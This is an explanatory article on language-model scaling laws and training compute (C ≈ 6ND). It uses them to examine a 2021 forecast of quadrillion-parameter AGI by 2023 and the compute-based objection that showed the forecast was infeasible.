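# Scaling laws and forecasts of quadrillion-parameter AI models

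## Parameters, training data and training compute

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a language model will perform from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers derive the formula by training many models, most of them small, and fitting a curve to the results. Developers use the curve to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use it to estimate how large future models will be. Some forecasts concern models with a quadrillion (10^15) parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A quadrillion-parameter model would be about 5,700 times larger.

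Ratios like this are easier to state in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. A quadrillion parameters is a little under four orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 has.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network that computes these probabilities through layers of multiplications and additions. Most of the parameters are numbers that the network multiplies by. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them slightly after each batch of text. N is the number of parameters.

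For a standard transformer, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates N as about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the layer width. GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion. Most of GPT-3's few remaining parameters are in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each item in the model's vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues excluded this table from N, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) included it. Including it changes N by less than half a percent at GPT-3's size, but in very small models the table can be a large share of the total.

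Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At that ratio, the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training correspond to somewhat more than 200 billion words. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training, including repeats. During its training, GPT-3 processed the English Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web crawl.

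The usual measure of performance is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token. To compute it, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, drop the minus sign and average the results over a large body of text. The unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction. The loss cannot fall to zero, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The loss also does not translate directly into abilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth decline in loss may conceal abrupt changes in what a model can do.

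### Training compute and the rule C ≈ 6ND

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often publish N and D but not C, which readers can estimate from the other two with a short rule.

Take a single parameter and a single token. To make its prediction, the network multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and a model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N operations per token. Many chips carry out the pair in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* still counts it as two, because chip makers do the same when they state the speed of their products. (Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a database of AI models.)

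Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the loss goes down. Here the computer must find two things at each parameter. One is how the loss responds to the parameter itself, which determines the adjustment. The other is how the loss responds to the incoming number, which the earlier layers need for their own adjustments. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows with the chain rule of calculus that each of these costs as much as the original multiplication and addition. The backward pass thus takes four operations per parameter per token. Two and four make six, and over D tokens the total is

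C ≈ 6ND

The four-to-two ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass operations has exceptions. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass gradients to, so Epoch AI counts as many operations in its backward pass as in its forward pass. With very small batches, updating the parameters also takes a noticeable share of the compute. Neither exception matters much for a model with 96 layers and batches of 3.2 million tokens.

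For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues reported 3.14 × 10^23, using the same method with the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years, to do that much computation. OpenAI used many slower V100 chips at once. In a worked example for a different OpenAI model, Epoch AI's *Estimation* assumes that a V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and that a training run achieves 30 percent of it. On those assumptions, training GPT-3 on a thousand V100s would have taken a little over three months.

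The 6ND approximation leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the same passage, because the computation it requires depends on the length of the passage as well as the size of the model. By the formula in How To Scale Your Model, attention takes more computation than everything else combined only when passages are longer, in tokens, than eight times the layer width. GPT-3 worked with passages of 2,048 tokens, and by the same formula, attention took about 2 percent as much computation as everything else. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations one by one for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. An error of 10 percent is negligible in a forecast that spans several orders of magnitude.

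The 6ND rule remains standard, with two amendments. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N must count only the parameters in use. The second amendment is for reinforcement learning, which developers now add after the initial training on text. In this stage, the model generates answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) keeps 6ND for the initial training of dense models, which use every parameter on every token, but counts eight operations per parameter for each token generated during reinforcement learning, or ten if a reference model also has to evaluate the answers.

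Since C depends on a product, the size of a model alone says little about what its training cost. Estimates in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, make this plain when set beside GPT-3:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Training compute (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
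| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took more compute to train. The two models with 8 billion parameters differ in training compute by a factor of 36. The first model in Epoch AI's database with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. That estimate is more than 300 times GPT-3's compute, but Grok-3's parameter count can't be inferred from it.

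### Power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws, formulas of the form y = k × x^p, where k and p are constants. Their defining property is that multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x.

Suppose a model with 1 million parameters has a loss of 4.00 nats, and every tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by 20 percent. The loss is then 3.20 at 10 million parameters, 2.56 at 100 million and 2.05 at a billion. Each increase adds ten times as many parameters as the one before but lowers the loss by less (0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51), so on ordinary axes the curve drops steeply and then flattens out. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal factors, every tenfold increase moves the point right by one fixed distance and down by another, so the points lie on a straight line. Taking logarithms of both sides of y = k × x^p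 gives log y = log k + p × log x, the equation of a line whose slope is the exponent p. In this example, p is the base-ten logarithm of 0.8, about −0.1.

Research papers nearly always plot these curves on logarithmic axes, which can make the gains from scale look larger than they are. Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* redraws the published curves on ordinary axes and points out that, contrary to many popular accounts, improvement gets much harder as models grow. The measured exponents are small. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, provided there is enough training text. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in size, would multiply it by 0.59. The straight line on the logarithmic plot must also flatten at some point, because no model can remove all of the loss, and many later formulas add a constant for the part that remains.

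### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed amount of compute, the product of N and D is fixed, so a developer can raise one only by lowering the other. GPT-3's compute could also have trained a model of 17.5 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, or one of 1.75 trillion parameters on 30 billion tokens. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small lacks the capacity to learn all it could from the text, and one that is too large gets too little text to set its parameters well.

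As a toy example, suppose the avoidable part of the loss is 1/N + 1/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, both in made-up units. Suppose also that the compute budget requires N × D = 100. If N is 1 and D is 100, or the reverse, the sum is 1.01. If N is 20 and D is 5, it is 0.25. The sum reaches its minimum, 0.20, when both are 10.

Researchers call the split with the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute *compute-optimal*. To find it, Hoffmann and colleagues ran an experiment with nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of various sizes, set the number of tokens to use up the budget, and plotted the final loss against size. Each budget produced a U-shaped curve with a clear minimum. Such curves are fairly flat near the minimum, as in the toy example. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model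 anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size can reach the same loss with at most 20 percent more compute. A developer who prefers a smaller model for other reasons, such as the cost of running it, therefore gives up little by choosing one moderately below the optimal size.

Forecasts depend on how the point of lowest loss moves as compute budgets grow. Quadrupling the toy budget, so that N × D = 400, changes the best split to N = 20 and D = 20, which doubles the model's size. The best N therefore grows as the square root of C, or C^0.5. Real experiments also suggest a power law, in which compute-optimal N grows as C^a, where a is called the size exponent. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, compute-optimal D then grows as C^(1−a). The toy exponent is one half only because the two parts of the loss shrink at the same rate. If the part due to scarce text were 1/D² instead, it would shrink faster as text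 was added, so most of any new compute would go into size, and the exponent would be two thirds.

The exponent a is estimated from experiments, and the two best-known estimates differ. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.5. When compute grows a hundredfold, the compute-optimal model becomes 29 times larger if the exponent is 0.73 and 10 times larger if it is 0.5.

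### From compute to size and from size to compute

The question of how large a model a given compute budget favors is easy to confuse with the question of how much compute a model of a given size requires.

A model can be trained with far less compute than the budget at which its size would be optimal. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that the best model for that budget would have about 50 billion parameters and be trained on roughly a trillion tokens. According to their table, 175 billion parameters would be optimal with 3.7 trillion tokens and 3.85 × 10^24 FLOP, about twelve times the compute OpenAI used. (The paper's running text gives a slightly higher figure, 4.41 × 10^24 FLOP.) Similarly, the paper's advice that a trillion-parameter model is unlikely to be optimal below 10^26 FLOP does not rule out training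 one with less compute.

If the compute-optimal model size N grows as C^a, where C is training compute, then the compute at which a given size becomes optimal grows as N^(1/a). With a at 0.5, a model ten times as large requires 100 times the compute, while with a at 0.73 it requires about 23 times as much. A higher exponent therefore makes very large models seem achievable sooner.

If training need not be compute-optimal, a model's parameter count determines only the compute per training token, and the total depends on how many tokens its developers choose to use. A dense model with a quadrillion parameters needs 6 × 10^15 FLOP per training token. Training it on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3, would take 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, though this would be a very poor use of the compute. At GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, the model would need 1.7 quadrillion tokens and about 10^31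 FLOP.

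## The 2021 forecast of a quadrillion parameters and the objection to it

In July 2021, a participant in an online discussion of AI forecasting asked others to imagine that it was 2031 and that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do the whole range of human intellectual work) had arrived. They were to explain why people should have seen it coming in 2021. One contributor wrote a retrospective dated 12 July 2031, in which networks with 100 trillion parameters appeared in 2022 and a network with a quadrillion parameters became the first AGI in 2023.

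The retrospective was a story that contained a forecast. Its writer said the events after 2021 were what one should expect if AGI was close, and were fairly probable in any case. When a reader objected that the dates were much too early, the writer defended them by citing the growth in network sizes since 2018.

### The trend in model sizes

The forecaster's evidence was a list of four systems. The table adds the two predictions and the growth from each row to the next.

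| System | Year | Parameters | Growth over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 117 million | |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 13-fold |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 117-fold |
| ZeRO-Infinity | 2021 | 32 trillion | 183-fold |
| Predicted | 2022 | 100 trillion | 3-fold |
| Predicted | 2023 | 1 quadrillion | 10-fold |

The last two recorded increases were each about a hundredfold, and the forecaster took a hundredfold a year as the current pace. The forecaster pointed out that the prediction was cautious by that standard. Another hundredfold increase from 32 trillion parameters would have passed a quadrillion in 2022.

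ZeRO-Infinity doesn't belong in the list because it is Microsoft software for fitting very large networks onto a limited number of chips. The 32 trillion figure is a network size it could handle, not the size of a finished language model. Even without that entry, sizes grew about 39-fold a year on average from GPT to GPT-3, and at that rate models would still have reached a quadrillion parameters in late 2022. The forecast therefore depended on whether the pace could last, and the evidence for that was two increases, from GPT to GPT-2 and from GPT-2 to GPT-3, both by OpenAI.

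The second of those steps was unusual. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, the model was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network and cost about $5 million to train. A large technology company can find $5 million in an ordinary research budget, but it can't repeat the step many times. If models grow a hundredfold a year and all train on the same amount of text, compute grows a hundredfold a year too. At constant prices, the cost of training would rise from $5 million in 2020 to $500 million in 2021, $50 billion in 2022 and $5 trillion in 2023.

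A later participant in the discussion, who had written that essay, explained the jump in terms of research budgets. In this account, GPT-3 had used up the slack in small industrial research budgets, and going much further would take vastly larger ones, on the order of a tenth of the cost of a single failed drug candidate. The participant thought that the money existed but that hardly anyone at the relevant companies believed in scaling strongly enough to spend it. Early reactions to GPT-3 fit that account. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) reports that many people scoffed at the paper and thought it a colossal waste to train a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. More than a year after GPT-3, dense models were still about its size.

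### Parameters as synapses

These sizes mattered because the forecaster also treated one parameter as roughly equivalent to one synapse, a connection between two nerve cells. On this scale, GPT was comparable to an ant (with very wide error bars), GPT-2 to a bee, GPT-3 to a mouse and a 32-trillion-parameter network to a cat. A human brain came out at 100 trillion, so the network forecast for 2023 would have ten times as many connections as a person.

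Comparing parameters to synapses is relevant to what such a network could do, not to whether anyone could build it by 2023. The forecaster's own examples count against the comparison. The retrospective credited GPT-3 with college-level work in law and history. If a network the size of a mouse's brain can do that, then either a parameter does much more than a synapse or those skills need far less than a human brain. The forecaster argued that a mouse has to use most of its brain to run its body, while a network can put everything into the task. That may be so, but it would mean that the parameter count alone is a poor guide to ability. Others in such discussions have put the uncertainty in how many parameters equal one synapse at several orders of magnitude in either direction, and careful brain-based estimates treat the number as a range.

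Forecasters could also judge which sizes mattered by extrapolating GPT-3's own results. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected the benchmark scores of the eight models that Brown and colleagues had tested to larger sizes. It cautioned that such scores could not be read directly off the scaling laws, because those laws predict the loss and the benchmarks measure other tasks. One forecaster who used extrapolations of this kind put human-level text prediction at roughly a quadrillion parameters or more. This gave the number some support apart from comparisons with the brain, but only as a threshold, not as a prediction of when models would reach it.

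### From parameters to compute

The main objection to the forecast came from a critic who left the trend in sizes aside and asked what a quadrillion-parameter model would take to train. The critic reasoned in orders of magnitude, starting from GPT-3:

1. A model with 100 trillion parameters is about 3 orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3.
2. According to the scaling laws, anyone who trained such a model would also train it for longer, by about 2 orders of magnitude.
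3. Compute is proportional to size times training length, so the total increase is about 5 orders of magnitude.
4. A quadrillion parameters is one more order of magnitude in size, which brings the increase in compute to "+6 OOMs or so".

The second step implies a scaling law. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, training a model of fixed size for longer means giving it more tokens, so the critic was assuming that tokens (D) should rise by two orders of magnitude when model size (N) rises by three. Compute (C) then rises by five orders of magnitude, so C grows as N^(5/3), and compute-optimal N grows as C^0.6. The critic used round figures and never wrote down an exponent. If "about 2" meant anything from 1.5 to 2.5, the exponent lies between 0.55 and 0.67. That range falls between the two published estimates, 0.73 and 0.5, though the 0.5 estimate did not appear until 2022.

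GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so six orders of magnitude more is about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That is enough compute to train a quadrillion-parameter model on about 52 trillion tokens, or one token for every 19 parameters, whereas GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens for every parameter. The critic's rule therefore results in a model with very little text for its size, and a rule that required more text would have made the forecast look even less feasible.

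Without the rounding, the same rule gives slightly higher figures. The last column below assumes that computation still costs what it did for GPT-3.

| Parameters | Size relative to GPT-3 | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Training compute | Cost at GPT-3's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 5.7 | 18 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | $90 million |
| 10 trillion | 57 | 850 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $4 billion |
| 100 trillion | 570 | 39,000 | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP | $200 billion |
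| 1 quadrillion | 5,700 | 1.8 million | 6 × 10^29 FLOP | $9 trillion |

The first row agrees with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which suggested that models with trillions of parameters could be built for perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Each further row multiplies the cost by about 46, so two more rows take it from the budget of a large research project to a sum that only a government could raise.

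The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.6, training a quadrillion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, which would cost $700 billion at GPT-3's price per FLOP. With an exponent of 0.5, it would take about 10^31 FLOP.

The argument has a gap, however, because a developer doesn't have to follow the compute-optimal rule. Training a quadrillion-parameter model on only GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 5,700 times GPT-3's compute instead of a million times, and would cost about $29 billion at GPT-3's price per unit of compute. The critic's six orders of magnitude are therefore the increase in compute that a sensible developer would use for a model of that size, not the minimum. But a sensible developer with $29 billion would build a smaller model, because by the critic's own rule the best model for that money has about 31 trillion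 parameters.

### Money and machines

If GPT-3's compute cost $5 million, a million times as much would cost $5 trillion. For comparison, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay on how far developers could scale up GPT-3, estimates that a public program with the Apollo program's share of the economy would now cost about $1 trillion. The forecaster accepted that nobody was likely to spend trillions by 2023.

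The critic expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to lower the price, but doubted that they could lower it a thousandfold in two years, and settled on about $10 billion. That estimate is generous, because getting from $5 trillion to $10 billion takes a 500-fold reduction, which is close to the thousandfold reduction the critic had just doubted. A hundredfold reduction would leave a cost of $50 billion, and a tenfold reduction would leave $500 billion.

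Better algorithms may also help less than the critic allowed. They mostly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, often by getting the same performance from a smaller model. A smaller model doesn't help a developer who wants a quadrillion parameters, because savings on a dense model of fixed size have to come from operations that cost less to run or from training on fewer tokens.

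The critic did not expect anyone to pay even $10 billion in 2023. The return was uncertain because the loss falls slowly as compute grows. In *Scaling AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) likewise expects larger investments to bring further gains, but with sharply diminishing returns.

An early critic of the forecast pointed out that scaling up takes years as well as money, because people have to build the supercomputers, write the software that divides the work among the chips, and get the budget approved. The critic doubted that any existing cluster was even a thousand times larger than the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and thought the forecast required a cluster tens or hundreds of thousands of times larger.

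Under Epoch AI's assumptions about the V100 chip, training GPT-3 would take 265 V100s running for a year, and a training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP would take about 265 million running for the same time. With chips ten times faster, it would still take more than 26 million. Spreading the work over ten years would reduce the number of chips by another factor of ten but move the completion date to the 2030s.

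Some enthusiasts thought the hardware was closer than this. A commenter in another discussion suggested that a few hundred wafer-sized chips, made with methods the industry had already planned, could easily train a quadrillion-parameter model. (A wafer is the disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into many separate chips.) If "a few hundred" means 300, each would have to match nearly 900,000 V100s to finish the critic's training run in a year. Even the smaller run, with 300 billion tokens, would require each to match about 5,000. A wafer fits fewer than a hundred V100-sized chips, and the commenter expected the planned methods to increase density by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

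### Storing a model and training it

The forecaster answered the objection about cost by arguing that networks had grown so fast partly because they had become cheaper to run. Microsoft intended its ZeRO software to make networks on the scale of 100 trillion parameters affordable, and parts of the industry seemed to believe it would work. A participant replied by recalling that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had spoken of 100-trillion-parameter models by 2023. The participant suspected that this was either optimistic marketing or a reference to sparse models, which are much cheaper to train than dense models of the same size.

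These claims were about 100 trillion parameters, a tenth of the quadrillion in dispute. The forecaster had already admitted not knowing how interested the industry was in going further.

The answer also conflated two obstacles, memory and arithmetic. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the space needed to store GPT-3 as 500 to 800 gigabytes, so a quadrillion-parameter model would need roughly 3 to 5 petabytes, far more than any single chip can hold. Software can help with this by dividing a model among many chips or keeping part of it in slower, cheaper storage, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. If a developer used such software to fit a dense model of 100 trillion parameters onto 10,000 V100s, training it on only as much text as GPT-3 was trained on would still take about 15 years.

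The participant who had written *The Scaling Hypothesis* made this point with some impatience, asking whether the developer planned to leave the machine running for a decade or two. The participant then recommended that forecasters stop discussing parameters and count only compute. When software can hold a model far larger than anyone can afford to train, a large parameter count is no longer evidence of a large effort. Sparse models had already weakened the link between parameter count and compute. The participant expected it to weaken further if researchers adopted designs in which a small set of parameters generates a much larger set while the model runs, since it would be unclear which set to count.

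The participant also argued that the internet had plenty of text, so only compute would limit progress. This part of the argument has held up less well, because whether there is enough text depends on how many tokens a large model needs, and the critic's rule set that number low.

The shift from parameters to compute also happened in regulation, where governments have widely adopted thresholds that single out AI models for oversight when their training compute exceeds a set figure. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether passing a particular amount of compute really changes the risk a model poses. Compute was still the more useful measure for the 2021 forecast. A quadrillion parameters by 2023 sounds like the next point on a curve, but the difficulty is plain when the forecast is restated as a million times GPT-3's compute within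 three years of GPT-3.

### What developers had built by 2023

No developer announced a dense model with anything close to 100 trillion parameters in 2022, or a quadrillion in 2023. Google's PaLM, one of the largest dense models of the period, has 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. In August 2021, a few weeks after the exchange, the scenario *What 2026 looks like* predicted that the largest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters and take a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Some readers found that size surprisingly small after the hundredfold jump to GPT-3. The scenario's author explained that companies would put more of their compute into longer training and better data, partly because larger models cost more to run.

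OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 67 times GPT-3's. Compute had therefore grown by 1.8 orders of magnitude in a little under three years. The critic had calculated that a quadrillion parameters would need an increase of six orders of magnitude, or about 15,000 times more compute than GPT-4 used. With GPT-4's compute, OpenAI could have trained a dense quadrillion-parameter model on only 3.5 billion tokens, just over one percent of GPT-3's training text. By the critic's rule, the best size for that much compute was around 2 trillion parameters.

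The forecast of model size failed for the reason the critic gave, but at least one participant thought the forecast of ability did better. Early in 2023, this participant returned to the discussion with an estimate of ChatGPT's IQ and called the retrospective, if anything, too conservative, having not expected that level of performance until the middle of the year. An IQ test is weak evidence about a language model, and ChatGPT was not the AGI in the story. But if its abilities did arrive early, they arrived in a model far smaller than the 100 trillion parameters forecast for 2022, which weakens the premise that such abilities required brain-sized networks.

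The critic had argued only that a quadrillion parameters was out of reach by 2023. Every step of the argument depended on conditions that change over time, namely the price of computation, the size of existing clusters and how much companies were willing to spend. Another forecaster of the period could not rule out that a crash program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, if it used sparse training, might reach a quintillion parameters, a thousand times more, within 15 years. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that pace held, which would require spending to keep rising steeply, training runs would reach a million times GPT-3's compute in about 2029.

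## The 2020 scaling law for model size

In July 2021, forecasters estimated model size from a compute budget using a rule that Kaplan and colleagues had published in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3 appeared. Researchers have since replaced the rule, but it still matters for the quadrillion-parameter forecast because it was more favorable to very large models than any other rule in use at the time.

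### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their text came from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. The full collection had 23 billion tokens, and they cut it down to subsets as small as 22 million tokens to measure the effect of scarce data. Most runs updated the parameters 250,000 times, using a batch of 524,288 tokens each time, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the full collection. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on this schedule takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and GPT-3 took about 270 times as much. A quadrillion-parameter model would be 670,000 times as large as the largest model they tested.

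"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left the embedding table out of N, the parameter count, because with the table included, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size. Without it, models of different depths fell on a single line, apart from a few with extreme shapes. One of the paper's small models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 393,000 parameters outside the embedding table and 6.6 million in it, nearly 17 times as many.

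A model's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so N alone was enough to describe a model's size.

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. In most runs it rose for the first 3,000 updates and then fell along a cosine curve to zero at the end. Kaplan and colleagues tried other schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice hardly mattered. But to find the best model for a small compute budget, they read the loss partway through long runs, before the learning rate had fallen to zero, instead of training new, shorter runs. They cautioned that short runs might work better with a higher learning rate, which they had not tried.

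### The fitted laws

The results gave three power laws, each for a case in which one factor limits how low the loss can go and the others are plentiful. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 floating-point operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Limiting factor | Predicted loss in nats | Effect of ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16 percent lower |
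| Tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20 percent lower |
| Compute (C) | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11 percent lower |

The law for compute assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget. That size follows a power law of its own:

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73

Ten times more compute therefore calls for a model about five times larger and about twice as much text.

C in this formula is an estimate of the compute each run would have needed with very small batches. Kaplan and colleagues made this adjustment because large batches let more chips work at once but waste computation beyond a certain size. A run at the batch size they recommended as a compromise needs twice as much compute and text as one with very small batches. Without the adjustment, their fit had a higher exponent of 0.88, which *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) later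 came close to reproducing.

The laws fitted well over six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute, but only a little over two in data. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from them at the upper end of these ranges. They had no theory to explain the laws, and cautioned that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. Some of their working rules clearly did not extend far. Their formula for choosing the learning rate gives a negative number for any model with more than about 12 billion parameters.

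### Why the rule favors large models

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the course of a training run. It splits the loss into a part that depends on size and a part that depends on S, the number of updates:

L = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The exponents differ by a factor of ten. Lowering the size part of the loss by 5 percent requires doubling the model, while lowering the other part by the same percentage takes only 7 percent more updates. The best batch size also grows as the loss falls, here by about 29 percent, so the larger model processes about 38 percent more text. Compute therefore rises 2.8-fold, which means that model size grows as compute to the power of about 0.7. Kaplan and colleagues calculated an exponent of 0.71 in a similar way and measured 0.73 directly.

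The formula also implies that developers should stop training early. At the best split, the loss is still about 10 percent above the level the model would reach if training continued indefinitely. Researchers at the time usually trained to perhaps within 2 percent of that level. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer could reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute by using a model 2.7 times larger and making 7.7 times fewer updates, and they suggested that model size may matter more than the amount of data.

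OpenAI partly followed this advice. In *the scaling inconsistency*, a commentary on the company's scaling papers, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that Brown and colleagues cited the analysis to explain why they had trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. But for GPT-3's compute, the formula gives about 520 billion parameters, three times GPT-3's actual size.

### A quadrillion parameters under the rule

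To find the compute at which a quadrillion parameters would be optimal, divide 10^15 by 1.3 × 10^9, which gives about 769,000, and raise the result to the power 1/0.73. The answer is 1.16 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days, or 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP. Dividing by 6N gives 1.7 trillion tokens. (A run at the recommended batch size would double both figures. Starting from GPT-3 instead of the published constant gives 4 × 10^28 FLOP, because GPT-3 was smaller than the rule recommended.)

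The table repeats the calculation for smaller models. Its last column shows how much text a model of each size needs to avoid overfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of the training text that don't help with new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that avoiding this takes roughly 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens.

| Parameters | Training compute | Relative to GPT-3 | Tokens under the rule | Tokens to avoid overfitting |
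|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 | 130 billion | 4 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 58 | 300 billion | 21 trillion |
| 100 trillion | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,400 | 710 billion | 110 trillion |
| 1 quadrillion | 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP | 32,000 | 1.7 trillion | 630 trillion |

According to Lohn, trillion-parameter models seemed imminent in those years. The first row helps explain why, since by this rule such a model needed only two and a half times GPT-3's compute. A quadrillion-parameter model would have needed 32,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $160 billion at GPT-3's price per unit of compute.

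The amount of text is the least believable part of the result. The model would be 5,700 times larger than GPT-3 but would be trained on less than six times as much text. It would have 600 parameters per token, and since a parameter normally takes up at least as much memory as a token, the model would take up hundreds of times more memory than its training text. The experiments don't support such a ratio. For the largest model that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the same rule gives about eight tokens per parameter.

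The shortfall against the last column is less decisive than it looks. The overfitting formula describes models that train until their loss stops improving, which, as Kaplan and colleagues noted, is not the most efficient use of compute. A more serious problem is that the compute and data laws contradict each other. With 1.16 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.05 nats, but the data law gives 1.39 nats as the lowest loss any model can reach with 1.7 trillion tokens, and 1.30 with twice as many.

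### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues had found this contradiction and worked out where it begins. Under their rule, the amount of training text grows with compute only as about C^0.27. The data law gives the lowest possible loss for a given amount of text, and this minimum falls as the text grows, with an exponent of 0.095. The minimum therefore falls with compute as C^−0.026, since 0.27 × 0.095 is 0.026. The compute law has the loss falling about twice as fast, as C^−0.050. On logarithmic axes, the two laws are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

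With the paper's constants, the predicted loss at one petaflop/s-day is 2.66 nats, a quarter above the floor of 2.12. The gap narrows slowly as compute grows, and the two meet at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days, where the best model has 1.2 trillion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues gave the crossing in round numbers as 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, at a loss of about 1.7 nats.

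They called these numbers highly uncertain, possibly off by an order of magnitude in either direction. The lines are nearly parallel, so a slight change in one slope moves the crossing a long way. With the other constants unchanged, raising the size exponent of 0.73 by 5 percent would move the crossing to about 3,500 petaflop/s-days, and lowering it by 5 percent would move it to about 53,000.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws must break down at or before the crossing. They also guessed that a model at the crossing might have learned all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would estimate how unpredictable language itself is. In January 2020 they thought the crossing was still many orders of magnitude away. Within the year, GPT-3 was trained with about a third of the compute at that point.

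A quadrillion-parameter model would be a thousand times larger than the model at the crossing point and would use more than 10,000 times as much compute. Even if the lines cross at 10 trillion parameters, it would still be a hundred times past the crossing. The figure of 10^28 FLOP is calculated correctly, but from a formula whose inventors did not expect it to hold at that scale.

### Images, video and mathematics

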